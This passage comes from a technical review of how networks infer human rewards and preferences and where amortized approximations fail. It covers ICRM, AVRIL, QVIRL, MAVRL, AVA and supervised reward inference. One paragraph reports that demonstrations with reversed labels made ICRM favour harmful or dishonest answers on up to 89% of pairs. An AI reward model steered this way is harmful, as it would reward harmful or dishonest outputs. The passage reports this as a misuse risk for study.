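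For a training pair in which A was the preferred answer, the loss is

loss = −E_q[ log z ] + (λ / N) × KL( q ‖ uniform ).

The first term is small when q puts most of its probability on high values of z. The second penalizes q for departing from the uniform distribution, which represents having no idea who will win. Hong and colleagues use the uniform distribution because they can't compute the true prior, which would depend on the demonstrations. Dividing λ by N weakens the penalty as demonstrations accumulate, which lets the network become more confident. When λ / N equals 1, the loss is the negative ELBO.

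Hong and colleagues prove that if μ and τ can take any values for one training pair, the loss has a single minimum. Apart from a constant, the loss equals λ / N times the KL divergence of q from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + N/λ and 1. The minimum is therefore that distribution, and its mean is

μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With λ = 1, the mean is 0.67 for one demonstration and 0.94 for sixteen. With λ = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the means are 0.92 and 0.99.

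For λ = 1, this is also what an observer with a uniform prior would believe after watching A beat B N times in a row, so the schedule in effect counts the one observed preference N times. The formula doesn't depend on the content of the demonstrations, so sixteen irrelevant demonstrations give the same optimum as sixteen informative ones.

The theorem concerns free outputs for a pair whose winner is already known. A shared network has to answer without knowing the winner, and has to give the same answer for all pairs that look alike to it. Suppose A wins 70% of such pairs. Minimizing the average loss over both outcomes gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + 0.7N/λ and 1 + 0.3N/λ. For λ = 1, the means are as follows:

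| Demonstrations | Free outputs, winner known | Ideal shared network, A wins 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.68 |

The shared network's answer approaches 0.7, which is the sensible estimate, while the free optimum approaches certainty. Bayer and colleagues' formula for an encoder with missing evidence gives the same result if the missing evidence is the winner's identity. The gap between the network and the free optimum would therefore arise mostly because the network isn't given the label.

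Hong and colleagues did not measure an amortization gap. A useful reference for measuring one would be the exact posterior given only the demonstrations and the new pair. Computing that posterior would require a model of how standards vary and how they produce choices.

They did measure whether the network uses the demonstrations. They trained it with up to 16 demonstrations at a time and tested it with up to 64. Its average accuracy on RM-Bench was 60.5% with one demonstration, 67.4% with 16 and 70.8% with 64. A static reward model trained on the same preference data scored 70.2% with no demonstrations. The gap between that score and ICRM's score with 64 is smaller than the variation between ICRM's test runs. So on a conventional benchmark, ICRM needed dozens of demonstrations to match a model that had already learned the usual standard in training.

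ICRM's advantage over a reward model with a fixed standard is that it can adopt a new standard from demonstrations. When the experimenters reversed the demonstrations' labels to favour harmful or dishonest answers, ICRM chose by the reversed standard on up to 89% of new pairs. This ability also makes ICRM easy to misuse, and Hong and colleagues recommend restricting who can supply demonstrations.

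One calibration test reversed only a fraction of the demonstrations and checked whether ICRM followed the reversed standard on the same fraction of new moral-dilemma pairs. The average discrepancy was 0.099 with 8 demonstrations and 0.076 with 64, lower than for a language model asked to act as a judge. In a separate test on safety data with 32 demonstrations, the discrepancy was 0.25 without the KL penalty, 0.14 with a fixed penalty and 0.10 with the penalty that weakens as N grows, so adding a fixed penalty gave most of the improvement.

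This is an unusual sense of calibration. If 30% of a person's labels are reversed at random, an ideal observer who always picks the more likely winner should follow the majority standard on nearly every new pair, not depart from it on 30% of them. A low discrepancy shows that ICRM responds in proportion to the mixture of evidence, but not that its posterior is close to the exact one. The demonstrations also came from datasets and subject areas, so these results show adaptation to a shared standard more than to an individual.

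### A bias that more evidence does not remove

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a simpler network of the same type, in which a failure of sharing can be derived exactly. People differ in θ, the weights they place on each feature of an answer. For each of a person's past comparisons, the network multiplies the feature differences by +1 or −1, depending on which answer the person chose. It then averages the results and applies a learned linear map, which is the same for everybody.

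If there is a single feature and the two options always differ by 1 on it, the average difference between the chosen and rejected options approaches tanh(θ/2) over many choices, where θ is the person's weight on the feature. If nearly everyone in training has θ = 1, the average is 0.462, and the network learns to multiply it by 2.16. A new person with θ = 3 has an average of 0.905, so the network estimates their weight as 1.96. Collecting more choices from this person doesn't correct the estimate, because the average just gets closer to 0.905. With several features, the distortion can differ between features and change which answer scores higher.

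Sun and colleagues prove that, for some populations, the network mispredicts some people even with unlimited choices and perfect training. They attribute these errors to the binary labels, which record which option a person chose but not how strongly they preferred it. But under the Bradley–Terry model, how often a person chooses an option reveals the strength of the preference. Fitting that model separately to the new person's choices would recover θ = 3 from the same average, since tanh(3/2) = 0.905. The error is therefore an amortization gap, because the evidence is sufficient but the shared linear map fails to recover θ from it.

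In simulations, the linear network predicted 93.6% of choices correctly for people like those in training and 78.3% for a new kind of person. GPT-2's accuracy fell further, from 92.5% to 69.4%, even though it is not restricted to a linear map. Its errors therefore seem to come more from poor generalization to unfamiliar people than from a lack of capacity.

Adding response times raised accuracy on the new kind of person to 89.1% for the linear network and 87.5% for GPT-2. Sun and colleagues use a model of decision-making in which people decide faster when their preference is stronger. In that model, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the difference in reward, so a linear map is enough to recover θ. Response times also supply extra evidence, so the improvement doesn't measure only the amortization gap. In real data from 42 people choosing between foods,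 with 16 past choices per prediction, response times raised accuracy on held-out participants from 63.1% to 70.5%.

### Guessing intent from a prompt

A chatbot often has to guess what someone wants from a single message. The flight-booking agent in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) makes this inference explicitly, by keeping a posterior over how much a user cares about price, carrier and other features and updating it after each request. A language model that books the same flights might be approximating that posterior or following a rule of thumb, such as choosing the cheapest direct flight. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that the two are hard to tell apart in natural-language tasks because nobody knows the true posterior.

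Evidence of implicit inference therefore has to come from tasks with a known answer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes work by Reuter and colleagues, who trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) to infer the hidden variables of statistical models in one pass. The results were often close to those of slow, high-quality sampling. However, those networks were trained specifically for inference, while a chatbot is trained mainly to predict text and produce answers that raters prefer.

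Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, ran a more demanding test on human preferences, using simulated users. In each of five rounds, a language model sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences over departure time, duration, stops and price stay fixed, so an exact Bayesian assistant can serve as the reference. The researchers compared an untuned Gemma-2 9B with two tuned versions, one trained on the exact assistant's recommendations and the other on the users' true choices.

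The version tuned on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version tuned on true choices. The untuned model agreed little more often than the one-third expected by chance. When the first version disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last, as expected of an approximate posterior.

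A model could match the exact assistant's recommendations by using a good rule of thumb, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. Linear readouts recovered approximate beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both tuned models. They then altered those layers to represent a different preference and checked whether the recommendation changed when the exact assistant's would. The model tuned on the assistant's recommendations scored 0.77 on this test, and the one tuned on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance. The second model's middle layers therefore held some information about the user's preferences, but it had little effect on the recommendations.

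In a last test, the experimenters fed the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. For the model tuned on the assistant's recommendations, this raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, so most of its remaining error came from the beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that one pass through the network may only approximate the posterior because it has to serve every possible task. This would be an amortization gap, which they think more or better training might close. Imperfect readouts could also account for part of the error.

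Giving the same model more computation on the same case would provide stronger evidence for a gap. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* with a task about fictional proteins. Each prompt contained the prior, the relevant probabilities and the results of up to six experiments, and the model had to state the posterior over eight protein classes. When models had to answer immediately, their posteriors were already far from the exact ones after a few experiments. When three of the models could reason first, their divergence from the exact posterior was close to zero on problems where the posterior had a formula.

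On harder problems without a formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the calculation correctly but reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to a Python environment, it ran them, and its divergence also fell close to zero. Each comparison used the same evidence and weights, so the original errors came from too little computation for the individual case. But these prompts stated exactly how each hypothesis produces its evidence. When a person asks a chatbot for help, the model has to supply its own account of how people's goals lead to their words. If that account is wrong, the model can still infer the wrong intent even after longer reasoning.

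## Do fast approximations of the reward match the exact Bayesian answer?

Filbry, Melo and Gal could measure errors in their protein problems because they knew the exact posterior. Nobody knows the exact posterior over a person's reward function in a large environment. In a small grid world, a slow sampler can get very close to it, and researchers have used one to check two fast methods, AVRIL and QVIRL. QVIRL's results were fairly close to the sampler's, but AVRIL was badly overconfident. Most of the evidence suggests that this overconfidence, which could be mistaken for an amortization error, came from other shortcuts.

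### How AVRIL avoids repeated planning

The action values in the Boltzmann likelihood are called Q-values. The optimal Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9. Computing Q-values from rewards is the slow planning step, but the Bellman equation gives rewards from Q-values by subtraction:

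R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state).

Chan and van der Schaar built AVRIL around this fact. They had settings like intensive care in mind, where nobody can let a half-trained system treat patients to see what happens. AVRIL trains two networks together. The reward encoder takes in a state (and sometimes an action) and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward there. The Q-network outputs a single Q-value for each action. For every observed step, in which the person takes action a in state s and then action a′ in state s′, training maximizes

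log P(a | s, Q) − KL( q(R) ‖ prior ) + λ log q( Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′) ).

The first term is the Boltzmann probability of the person's actions, and the KL term keeps the encoder's distribution near the prior. The difference inside the last term is the reward that the two Q-values imply. Training can raise this term by moving the encoder's bell curve towards the implied reward, or by changing the Q-values until they imply a reward to which the encoder assigns high probability. The last term is a soft Bellman constraint, and λ sets its strength. Training takes minutes because the objective doesn't require solving a planning problem.

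Computing a true ELBO would require drawing many reward functions from q, the approximate posterior, and working out separate Q-values for each. AVRIL uses one set of Q-values for the whole distribution. Chan and van der Schaar call this "theoretically suspect", because a set of Q-values belongs to a single reward function, and they aim instead for a policy that reflects the expected reward.

AVRIL predicted clinicians' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics in hospital records at least as accurately as other imitation methods. Its reward uncertainty on a small grid was highest in places the demonstrations hadn't visited. Uncertainty should be highest there, but Chan and van der Schaar did not compare its size with that of an exact posterior.

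### Why AVRIL's uncertainty depends on λ

The AVRIL objective itself suggests why its uncertainty might be wrong. Suppose the prior for a reward is a bell curve with variance 1, and the encoder's mean already equals the reward that the Q-values imply. The encoder's variance v then affects only the last two terms, which contribute

−½ (v − log v) − ½ λ log v,

apart from constants. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = 1 − λ.

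In this result, the best variance does not depend on the number of demonstrations. A hundred visits to a state add a hundred copies of both terms, so the best variance is the same as after one visit (0.5 when λ = 0.5). When λ is close to 0, the encoder returns the prior's variance, and when λ reaches 1, the variance falls to zero. The variance is larger if the implied rewards disagree with the encoder's mean, but that disagreement measures inconsistency between two networks and is a poor guide to how much evidence there is.

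Bajgar and colleagues saw this kind of sensitivity when they tested AVRIL for the QVIRL paper, using a 3×3 grid and a prior with a standard deviation of 66. At λ = 0.1, AVRIL's posterior was essentially the prior. At λ = 0.2, the posterior standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it should have been between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states. The posterior collapsed well before λ = 1, possibly because each state had one reward but several actions. If the KL penalty applies once per state and the constraint once for each of five actions, the formula becomes 1 − 5λ, which reaches zero at λ = 0.2.

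AVRIL's average reward was also wrong, because the KL term pulls the encoder's means towards the prior mean, and the constraint carries this pull over to the implied rewards. The same Q-values can give rewards near the prior mean and still explain the person's actions, since small differences in value are enough to rank the actions correctly. On the 3×3 grid, AVRIL's estimated values stayed close to zero although the goal was worth 100, but its predictions of the person's actions were consistent with the demonstrations.

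### How QVIRL keeps the Q-values uncertain

QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, starts with a posterior over optimal Q-values and uses the Bellman equation to turn it into a posterior over rewards. Its encoder takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, plus a short list of numbers called an embedding. State-action pairs with similar embeddings get strongly correlated Q-values. Together, these outputs define a joint normal distribution over all the Q-values.

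The correlations matter because a reward is a difference between values. Suppose the value now and the value at the next step each have a standard deviation of 1, and γ = 0.9. If their correlation is 0.9, the reward has variance

1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19,

which is a standard deviation of 0.44. If we ignored the correlation, the standard deviation would be 1.35, about three times too large. If we treated both values as known, as AVRIL does, it would be zero.

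Two steps of the calculation have no exact formula, so QVIRL approximates them. One is the value of the best next action, which is the maximum of several uncertain Q-values. If two actions have independent Q-values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger is 0.56 on average. QVIRL replaces the distribution of this maximum with a bell curve that has the right mean and variance. A simpler version uses the action with the highest mean. In this example, it would put the maximum at 0 and overestimate the current reward by about 0.5.

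The other approximation is in the likelihood, which has to average over uncertain Q-values. In the café example, a step towards the café was worth 1 more than a step away, and with β = 2 the person stepped towards it with probability 0.88. If that difference is instead uncertain, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, QVIRL's formula lowers the probability to 0.79.

The QVIRL objective also differs from an ELBO in that it takes the logarithm of the average likelihood under q, whereas an ELBO averages the logarithm of the likelihood. As a result, moving q away from the prior raises the objective less. If the café and the library have equal prior probability and q can be any distribution, maximizing the QVIRL objective after one step east would put 0.75 on the café, compared with 0.88 under the exact posterior. Some of QVIRL's error could therefore remain even with an unrestricted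 q and no shared network.

### The test on 100 grid worlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random 8×8 grids. They drew each state's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. A simulated expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps each, so these covered at most 25 of the 64 states. The methods received the correct β, and QVIRL and the sampler also received the correct prior. Errors therefore came mainly from inference rather than from a wrong model of the expert.

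The reference was 5,000 samples from ValueWalk, the sampler that proposes Q-values first and calculates rewards from them. When Bajgar and colleagues introduced ValueWalk, they proved that its samples approach the true reward posterior as the number of samples grows. On a 3×3 grid, they also found no significant difference between its samples and the classic sampler's for any of the nine rewards.

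| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from the reference's action predictions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| True return when planning for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
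| True return when planning cautiously | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |

The first row gives the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100. Planning for AVRIL's mean reward was therefore worse than acting at random. The setup somewhat favored AVRIL, since the researchers chose the λ that brought it closest to the reference on ten other grids.

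QVIRL's coverage and log density are nearly perfect, but both measures are easy to do well on here. The true rewards were drawn from the prior, so ignoring the demonstrations and reporting the prior would also cover 90% of them. The prior's expected log density would be −2.52, only slightly below ValueWalk's −2.43, because 25 steps give little information about most of the individual rewards. AVRIL did much worse on both measures than it would have by ignoring the demonstrations and reporting the prior.

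The Wasserstein distance and the returns are better evidence for QVIRL. Its distance of 0.49 is about a sixth of the prior's standard deviation, though Bajgar and colleagues don't report how far the prior was from the reference. QVIRL's returns were close to ValueWalk's, except in the worst cases. Each method's cautious policy maximizes the average return over the worst tenth of the reward functions in that method's posterior. On the worst tenth of the reference posterior, QVIRL's cautious policy scored 49.7 and ValueWalk's 62.1, which suggests QVIRL captures the extremes of the posterior less well than its centre.

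Action predictions were a poor test of the reward posterior. AVRIL's reward posterior was more than three times as far from the reference as QVIRL's, but its action predictions were only a little further away, at 0.25 against 0.21.

Overconfidence also affects which demonstrations a system requests. In a further test, each method requested up to 30 expert demonstrations, one at a time, choosing each starting state to learn as much as possible about the reward. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly found AVRIL's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing demonstrations and used samplers instead.

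These criticisms of AVRIL come from the overlapping teams that developed ValueWalk and QVIRL. An independent test would carry more weight, though AVRIL's published objective does imply that its variance depends on λ.

### How much of the error comes from sharing a network?

AVRIL can have an amortization gap across states only when it uses a shared network. On small grids, researchers often replace the networks with tables. In the 3×3 test from the ValueWalk paper, AVRIL had a separate Q-value for each state and action and a separate mean and variance for each state's reward. Because the states shared no parameters, the amortization gap was zero by construction. AVRIL's posteriors were still far too narrow in some states, and the true rewards of both the goal and a hazard were extremely unlikely under them.

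The larger test on 8×8 grids probably had no shared network either. Bajgar and colleagues describe a version of QVIRL for small grids that stores the mean value of each state and a matrix of covariances, and they fit it to each grid's demonstrations separately. They attribute AVRIL's narrow posterior to its single estimate of Q, which ties the reward to one policy when many could be optimal. QVIRL's results support this explanation, because QVIRL is also a variational method that uses normal distributions, and it comes much closer to the reference when it keeps the Q-values uncertain.

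Another source of error is the approximation gap, which arises when the family of distributions a method can choose from doesn't include the exact posterior. In the ValueWalk paper's 3×3 grid, the expert always headed for a corner where the episode ended. The corner may have had a high reward, or the other states may have had negative rewards that the expert escaped by ending the episode. The exact posterior included both explanations, so the corner's reward could be negative only if other rewards were negative too. AVRIL gives each state's reward an independent normal distribution, which can't represent that dependence. Several of the exact posteriors were also skewed, which no normal distribution can match.

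Larger environments require a shared network, but no exact posterior is available there for comparison. After one demonstration on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with four possible actions, AVRIL's average log probability for the expert's actions on new trajectories was about −10. That corresponds to a probability of 0.00005, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. The cause could be overfitting, the single Q-estimate or the shared weights. Bajgar and colleagues also tried AVRIL with smaller networks, which did about as well or worse, but changing the size of a network doesn't isolate the effect of sharing it.

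QVIRL scaled further, to Atari games played from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations it scored 19.7 on Pong, where AVRIL scored −5.2 and IQ-Learn, a strong method without a reward posterior, scored 20.0. On Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701, AVRIL 658 and IQ-Learn 740. QVIRL's policies are competitive, but we can't tell from the scores whether its reward posterior is still accurate when one network has to cover every possible screen.

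### Adding comparisons, ratings and stops

*MAVRL*, presented at ICML in 2026, extends AVRIL to four types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. All four share one reward encoder, but each has its own likelihood. For comparisons, the model applies Bradley–Terry to the total rewards of two stretches of behaviour. For ratings, it adds noise to the total reward and uses learned thresholds to convert the result into a score, such as one to five. It treats stops as coming from a supervisor who becomes more likely to intervene as the agent's mistakes accumulate.

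Some types of feedback depend more on AVRIL's shortcut than others. The likelihoods for comparisons and ratings use rewards drawn from the encoder's distribution, so they include its uncertainty directly. The likelihoods for demonstrations and stops depend on Q-values, and MAVRL, like AVRIL, has only a single estimate of these. Adding comparisons or ratings could therefore correct some of the error in uncertainty estimates based on demonstrations alone.

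Independent bell curves also fit poorly when feedback covers a whole stretch of behaviour. Suppose a person rates a two-step walk, each step's reward has a prior variance of 1, and the rating is the sum of the two rewards plus noise with a variance of 0.1. Many pairs of rewards have nearly the same sum, so each reward remains uncertain, with an exact posterior variance of 0.52. The best independent bell curves under the ELBO have a variance of only 0.09. They can't represent that if one reward is higher, the other is probably lower, so they narrow around a single pair. The approximation gap is 0.88 nats, even if each reward's mean and variance are chosen freely.

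All the feedback in the MAVRL experiments came from simulations. The researchers trained policies on the inferred rewards and scored them by the true reward, again with 0 for a random policy and 100 for an approximately optimal one:

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
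| Grid with traps | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The combination of all four feedback types scored highest on all three grids, but it also used more feedback. When the researchers limited every method to 64 pieces of feedback per grid, the combination scored 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3, while comparisons alone scored 59.0, 70.0 and 74.5. Much of the combination's advantage in the table therefore seems to come from the extra data, although different types of feedback can still complement each other, and one pair scored 99.1 on the cliff grid.

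*MAVRL* also runs a sampler on the grids and calls sampling the gold standard for posterior inference. The sampler took about 155 seconds per run, while MAVRL took less than 5. The paper compares the two methods only on running time and the returns of the resulting policies. It doesn't report the distance between the two posteriors or how often MAVRL's intervals contained the true reward. It also measures how closely the inferred rewards matched the true ones, ignoring differences that don't affect which policy is best, but this doesn't show whether the encoder's uncertainty was right.

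### AVRIL's objective in language models

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies AVRIL's objective to text in a method called AVA, which treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. One output of the network gives a mean and a standard deviation for the reward after each token, and another gives the Q-values. For preference data, AVA raises the probability of tokens in chosen answers and lowers it for tokens in rejected answers. An extra term encourages a higher expected reward for the chosen answer.

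AVA's reward models picked the preferred answer slightly more often than Bradley–Terry models did. On helpfulness data, with BART as the starting model, AVA's accuracy was 74.8% and the Bradley–Terry model's was 67.6%. On harmlessness data, with GPT-2, they were nearly equal at 70.3% and 70.0%. Some of the improvement came from a non-Bayesian part of AVA, which weights rewards by the network's attention to each token. Without those weights, AVA's accuracy on the helpfulness data fell to 69.3%. Removing the prior and the Bellman constraint lowered it to 65.4%, so these parts also contributed.

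Neither result tests whether the posterior is accurate. A reward model can rank answers well even if every standard deviation is ten times too small, because the ranking uses only the means. When Cai and colleagues trained language models against AVA's rewards, they again used only the expected reward. AVA also keeps AVRIL's λ and single set of Q-values, so there is reason to doubt its uncertainty estimates until someone checks them.

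### How to measure the gap

None of these studies reports q*, the best permitted answer for each case, so the amortization gap is still unknown. MAVRL's grids would be a good place to measure it because they are small enough for a sampler and the reward encoder is a network that all states share. The *MAVRL* code release already includes trained models, the sampler and its results.

For each set of feedback, researchers could fit independent bell curves in several ways and make three comparisons:

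| Reference | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| The sampler's posterior | A separate mean and variance for each state, fitted with a true ELBO | The limits of independent bell curves |
| Separate means and variances fitted with a true ELBO | Separate means and variances fitted with MAVRL's objective | The cost of MAVRL's substitute objective |
| Separate means and variances fitted with MAVRL's objective | The shared network, trained with MAVRL's objective | The cost of sharing |

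The middle comparison is necessary because MAVRL trains on a substitute for the true ELBO, and under Cremer and colleagues' definition, the amortization gap would include the error from that substitution. To score every fit on the same scale, researchers could draw reward functions from each fit, solve the planning problem for each function, and estimate the true ELBO. This would be far too slow for routine training but manageable on a small grid.

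This experiment would measure the error from sharing a network across states, not across people. To measure the error from sharing across people, researchers would need to train an encoder on many simulated people, give it a new person's actions, and compare its estimate with a separate fit for that person.

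## Can a network learn to read goals straight from behaviour?

An encoder that infers a new person's goal in one pass must first learn from examples that pair behaviour with a known goal. Those examples can train either a forward network, which predicts what a person with a given goal would do, or an inverse network, which predicts the goal directly from the person's actions. Only the inverse network amortizes the inference about people, because the forward network still needs a search to find the goal that best explains the actions. In simulations, inverse networks have recovered goals from gestures and even from demonstrations aimed at the wrong place. They also make large errors on some inputs, and there is little evidence from real people.

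### Learning how a person plans

Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer that allows only for random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. If the observer thinks the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

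Shah and colleagues therefore train a network to imitate the person's planning, including its biases. The network takes in a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each action in each square. They use a value iteration network, whose layers repeat an approximate Bellman calculation. Each layer passes value from a square to its neighbours and then keeps the value of the best action. Because every step is differentiable, gradient descent can learn the planner by adjusting the weights, with the reward held fixed, until the predicted actions match the observed ones. It can also infer a reward by adjusting the reward function while the weights stay fixed.

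Behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they plan. Someone who perfectly maximizes a reward acts exactly like someone who perfectly minimizes its opposite. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and each of their two algorithms adds a further assumption:

- **Algorithm 1** needs some tasks with known rewards. It learns the planner from those tasks, freezes it, and infers the rewards in the remaining ones.
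- **Algorithm 2** needs no known rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal. It trains the planner on simulated optimal agents, uses it to make a first estimate of the rewards, and then adjusts planner and rewards together.

Neither algorithm can have an amortization gap across people, because both run gradient descent separately for each new reward. The shared network replaces the exact planner, so its errors change the likelihood, and a more careful search for the reward can't remove them.

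### What the learned planner cost

The experimenters simulated five biased demonstrators on random 14×14 grids with seven reward squares:

- A naive demonstrator overvalues the near future without expecting to be tempted, so it stops at a small reward on the way to a large one.
- A sophisticated demonstrator has the same weakness but foresees it, and takes a longer, more dangerous route around the temptation.
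- A myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead.
- An overconfident demonstrator underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to danger.
- An underconfident demonstrator overestimates that chance and makes long detours.

The twelve demonstrators were five suboptimal ones, an optimal one, and a noisy version of each of these six. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrated policies, and Algorithm 1 also received the true rewards for 7,000 of them. The score was the true reward earned by planning for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

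For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, Algorithm 1 86.9% and Algorithm 2 86.2%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a learned one "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results, averaged here over demonstrators with and without noise, support that conclusion only in part:

| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
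|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, near-optimal demonstrator assumed | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |
| Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann agent | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

Without noise, replacing the exact planner with a network that made the same assumption lowered the score by 9 points, and learning the biases barely helped. With noise, Algorithm 1 scored nearly twice as high as the exact planner, apparently because the exact planner assumed near-optimal choices. The comparison doesn't include an exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise, which would have been a better baseline. The experiment therefore shows that using a rough planner hurts performance, but not that exact planning with a standard noise assumption beats learning the biases.

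As with AVRIL, accurate predictions of actions didn't guarantee an accurate reward. When Algorithm 2 skipped its initial training on optimal agents, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions on new maps, more than any other method. But an agent planning with its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum true reward. The learned planner and the inferred reward were both wrong, and their errors offset each other when predicting actions. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the actions, partly because several actions are often equally good, but the rewards inferred with it let an agent earn 98.1% of the maximum.

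This early result used small grids and a 2016 network design. Shah and colleagues expected better differentiable planners to help, and recommended a middle ground between learning biases from scratch and assuming known ones. Some later work has taken that route. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues specify one kind of bias in advance, in what people attend to, and estimate it from people's actions with the help of deep reinforcement learning. They tested the method on artificial drivers in real road scenes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann model but adjusts the assumed rationality for each response.

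Language models can also replace the exact planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model generates plausible human actions for each candidate goal and compares them with what the person did, so the robot doesn't have to compute an optimal policy for every goal. Learning the biases remains difficult, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes doing so as an "ambitious approach".

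### Learning the goal directly

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents SRI, a method that uses no planner. SRI treats behaviour as an indication of a goal, whether or not the behaviour is an attempt to reach it. For example, pointing at a cup shows which cup you want, even though it doesn't move the cup.

Each training task consists of some behaviour trajectories, τ₁ to τ_N, and a separate sample of states labelled with their true rewards. An encoder f summarizes the trajectories, and a second network g predicts the reward in a state s from that summary. The loss is the average over tasks and states of

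( g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − r(s) )².

In the experiments, a transformer turned each trajectory into 100 numbers, and a second transformer, whose output doesn't depend on the order of the trajectories, combined them into a summary of 256 numbers. A small network turned the current state into 100 numbers, and another computed a reward from those numbers and the summary. The transformers run once per task and only the two small networks run at every step, so a robot can learn from the inferred reward with little extra computation.

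Squared error makes the ideal output a posterior mean. On the street with the café, 88% of people who take one step east want the café. If being there is worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, the prediction c with the lowest expected loss minimizes

0.88 × (1 − c)² + 0.12 × c²,

which gives c = 0.88. Planning for these average rewards also maximizes the expected return, because a return is a sum of rewards. But the average leaves out the uncertainty. An output of 0.88 could come from a person who probably wants the café or from one who definitely values it at 0.88, so it can't show a robot when to ask.

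SRI's error on a case is the difference between its output and the exact posterior mean for the same trajectories.

### What the theorem requires

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI's output approaches the posterior mean in every state as the number of training tasks grows, and that the resulting policies approach the best achievable expected return. The theorem covers any kind of behaviour, on conditions that a real system can only partly meet:

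| The theorem assumes | In a finite system |
|---|---|
| The spaces of states, observations, actions and network weights are compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary lists of numbers) | Designers can usually arrange this |
| The reward is continuous, and one limit applies to how sharply any network in the family can respond to a small change in its input | The robot tasks break this, because success adds a sudden bonus |
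| Rewards and returns are bounded | The experimenters scaled rewards to lie between −3 and 3 |
| Training minimizes squared error and finds the lowest possible value | Gradient descent may stop at a worse solution |
| Some setting of the weights gives the exact posterior mean | A small network may have to be inaccurate on some inputs |
| Sampling can reach every part of the state space | A finite sample misses some regions |
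| Training tasks come from the same distribution as later ones, and their number grows without limit | The experiments used 80 to 1,280 tasks, and new people may behave differently |

The recipe app from earlier violates the capacity assumption because its encoder had one weight for all users, so no amount of data could have made it right for both groups. The last assumption limits what "any kind of behaviour" means. SRI can learn that people in its training data point to the left of what they want, but it will misread a newcomer who points to the right. If behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, the best possible output is the average reward in the training population.

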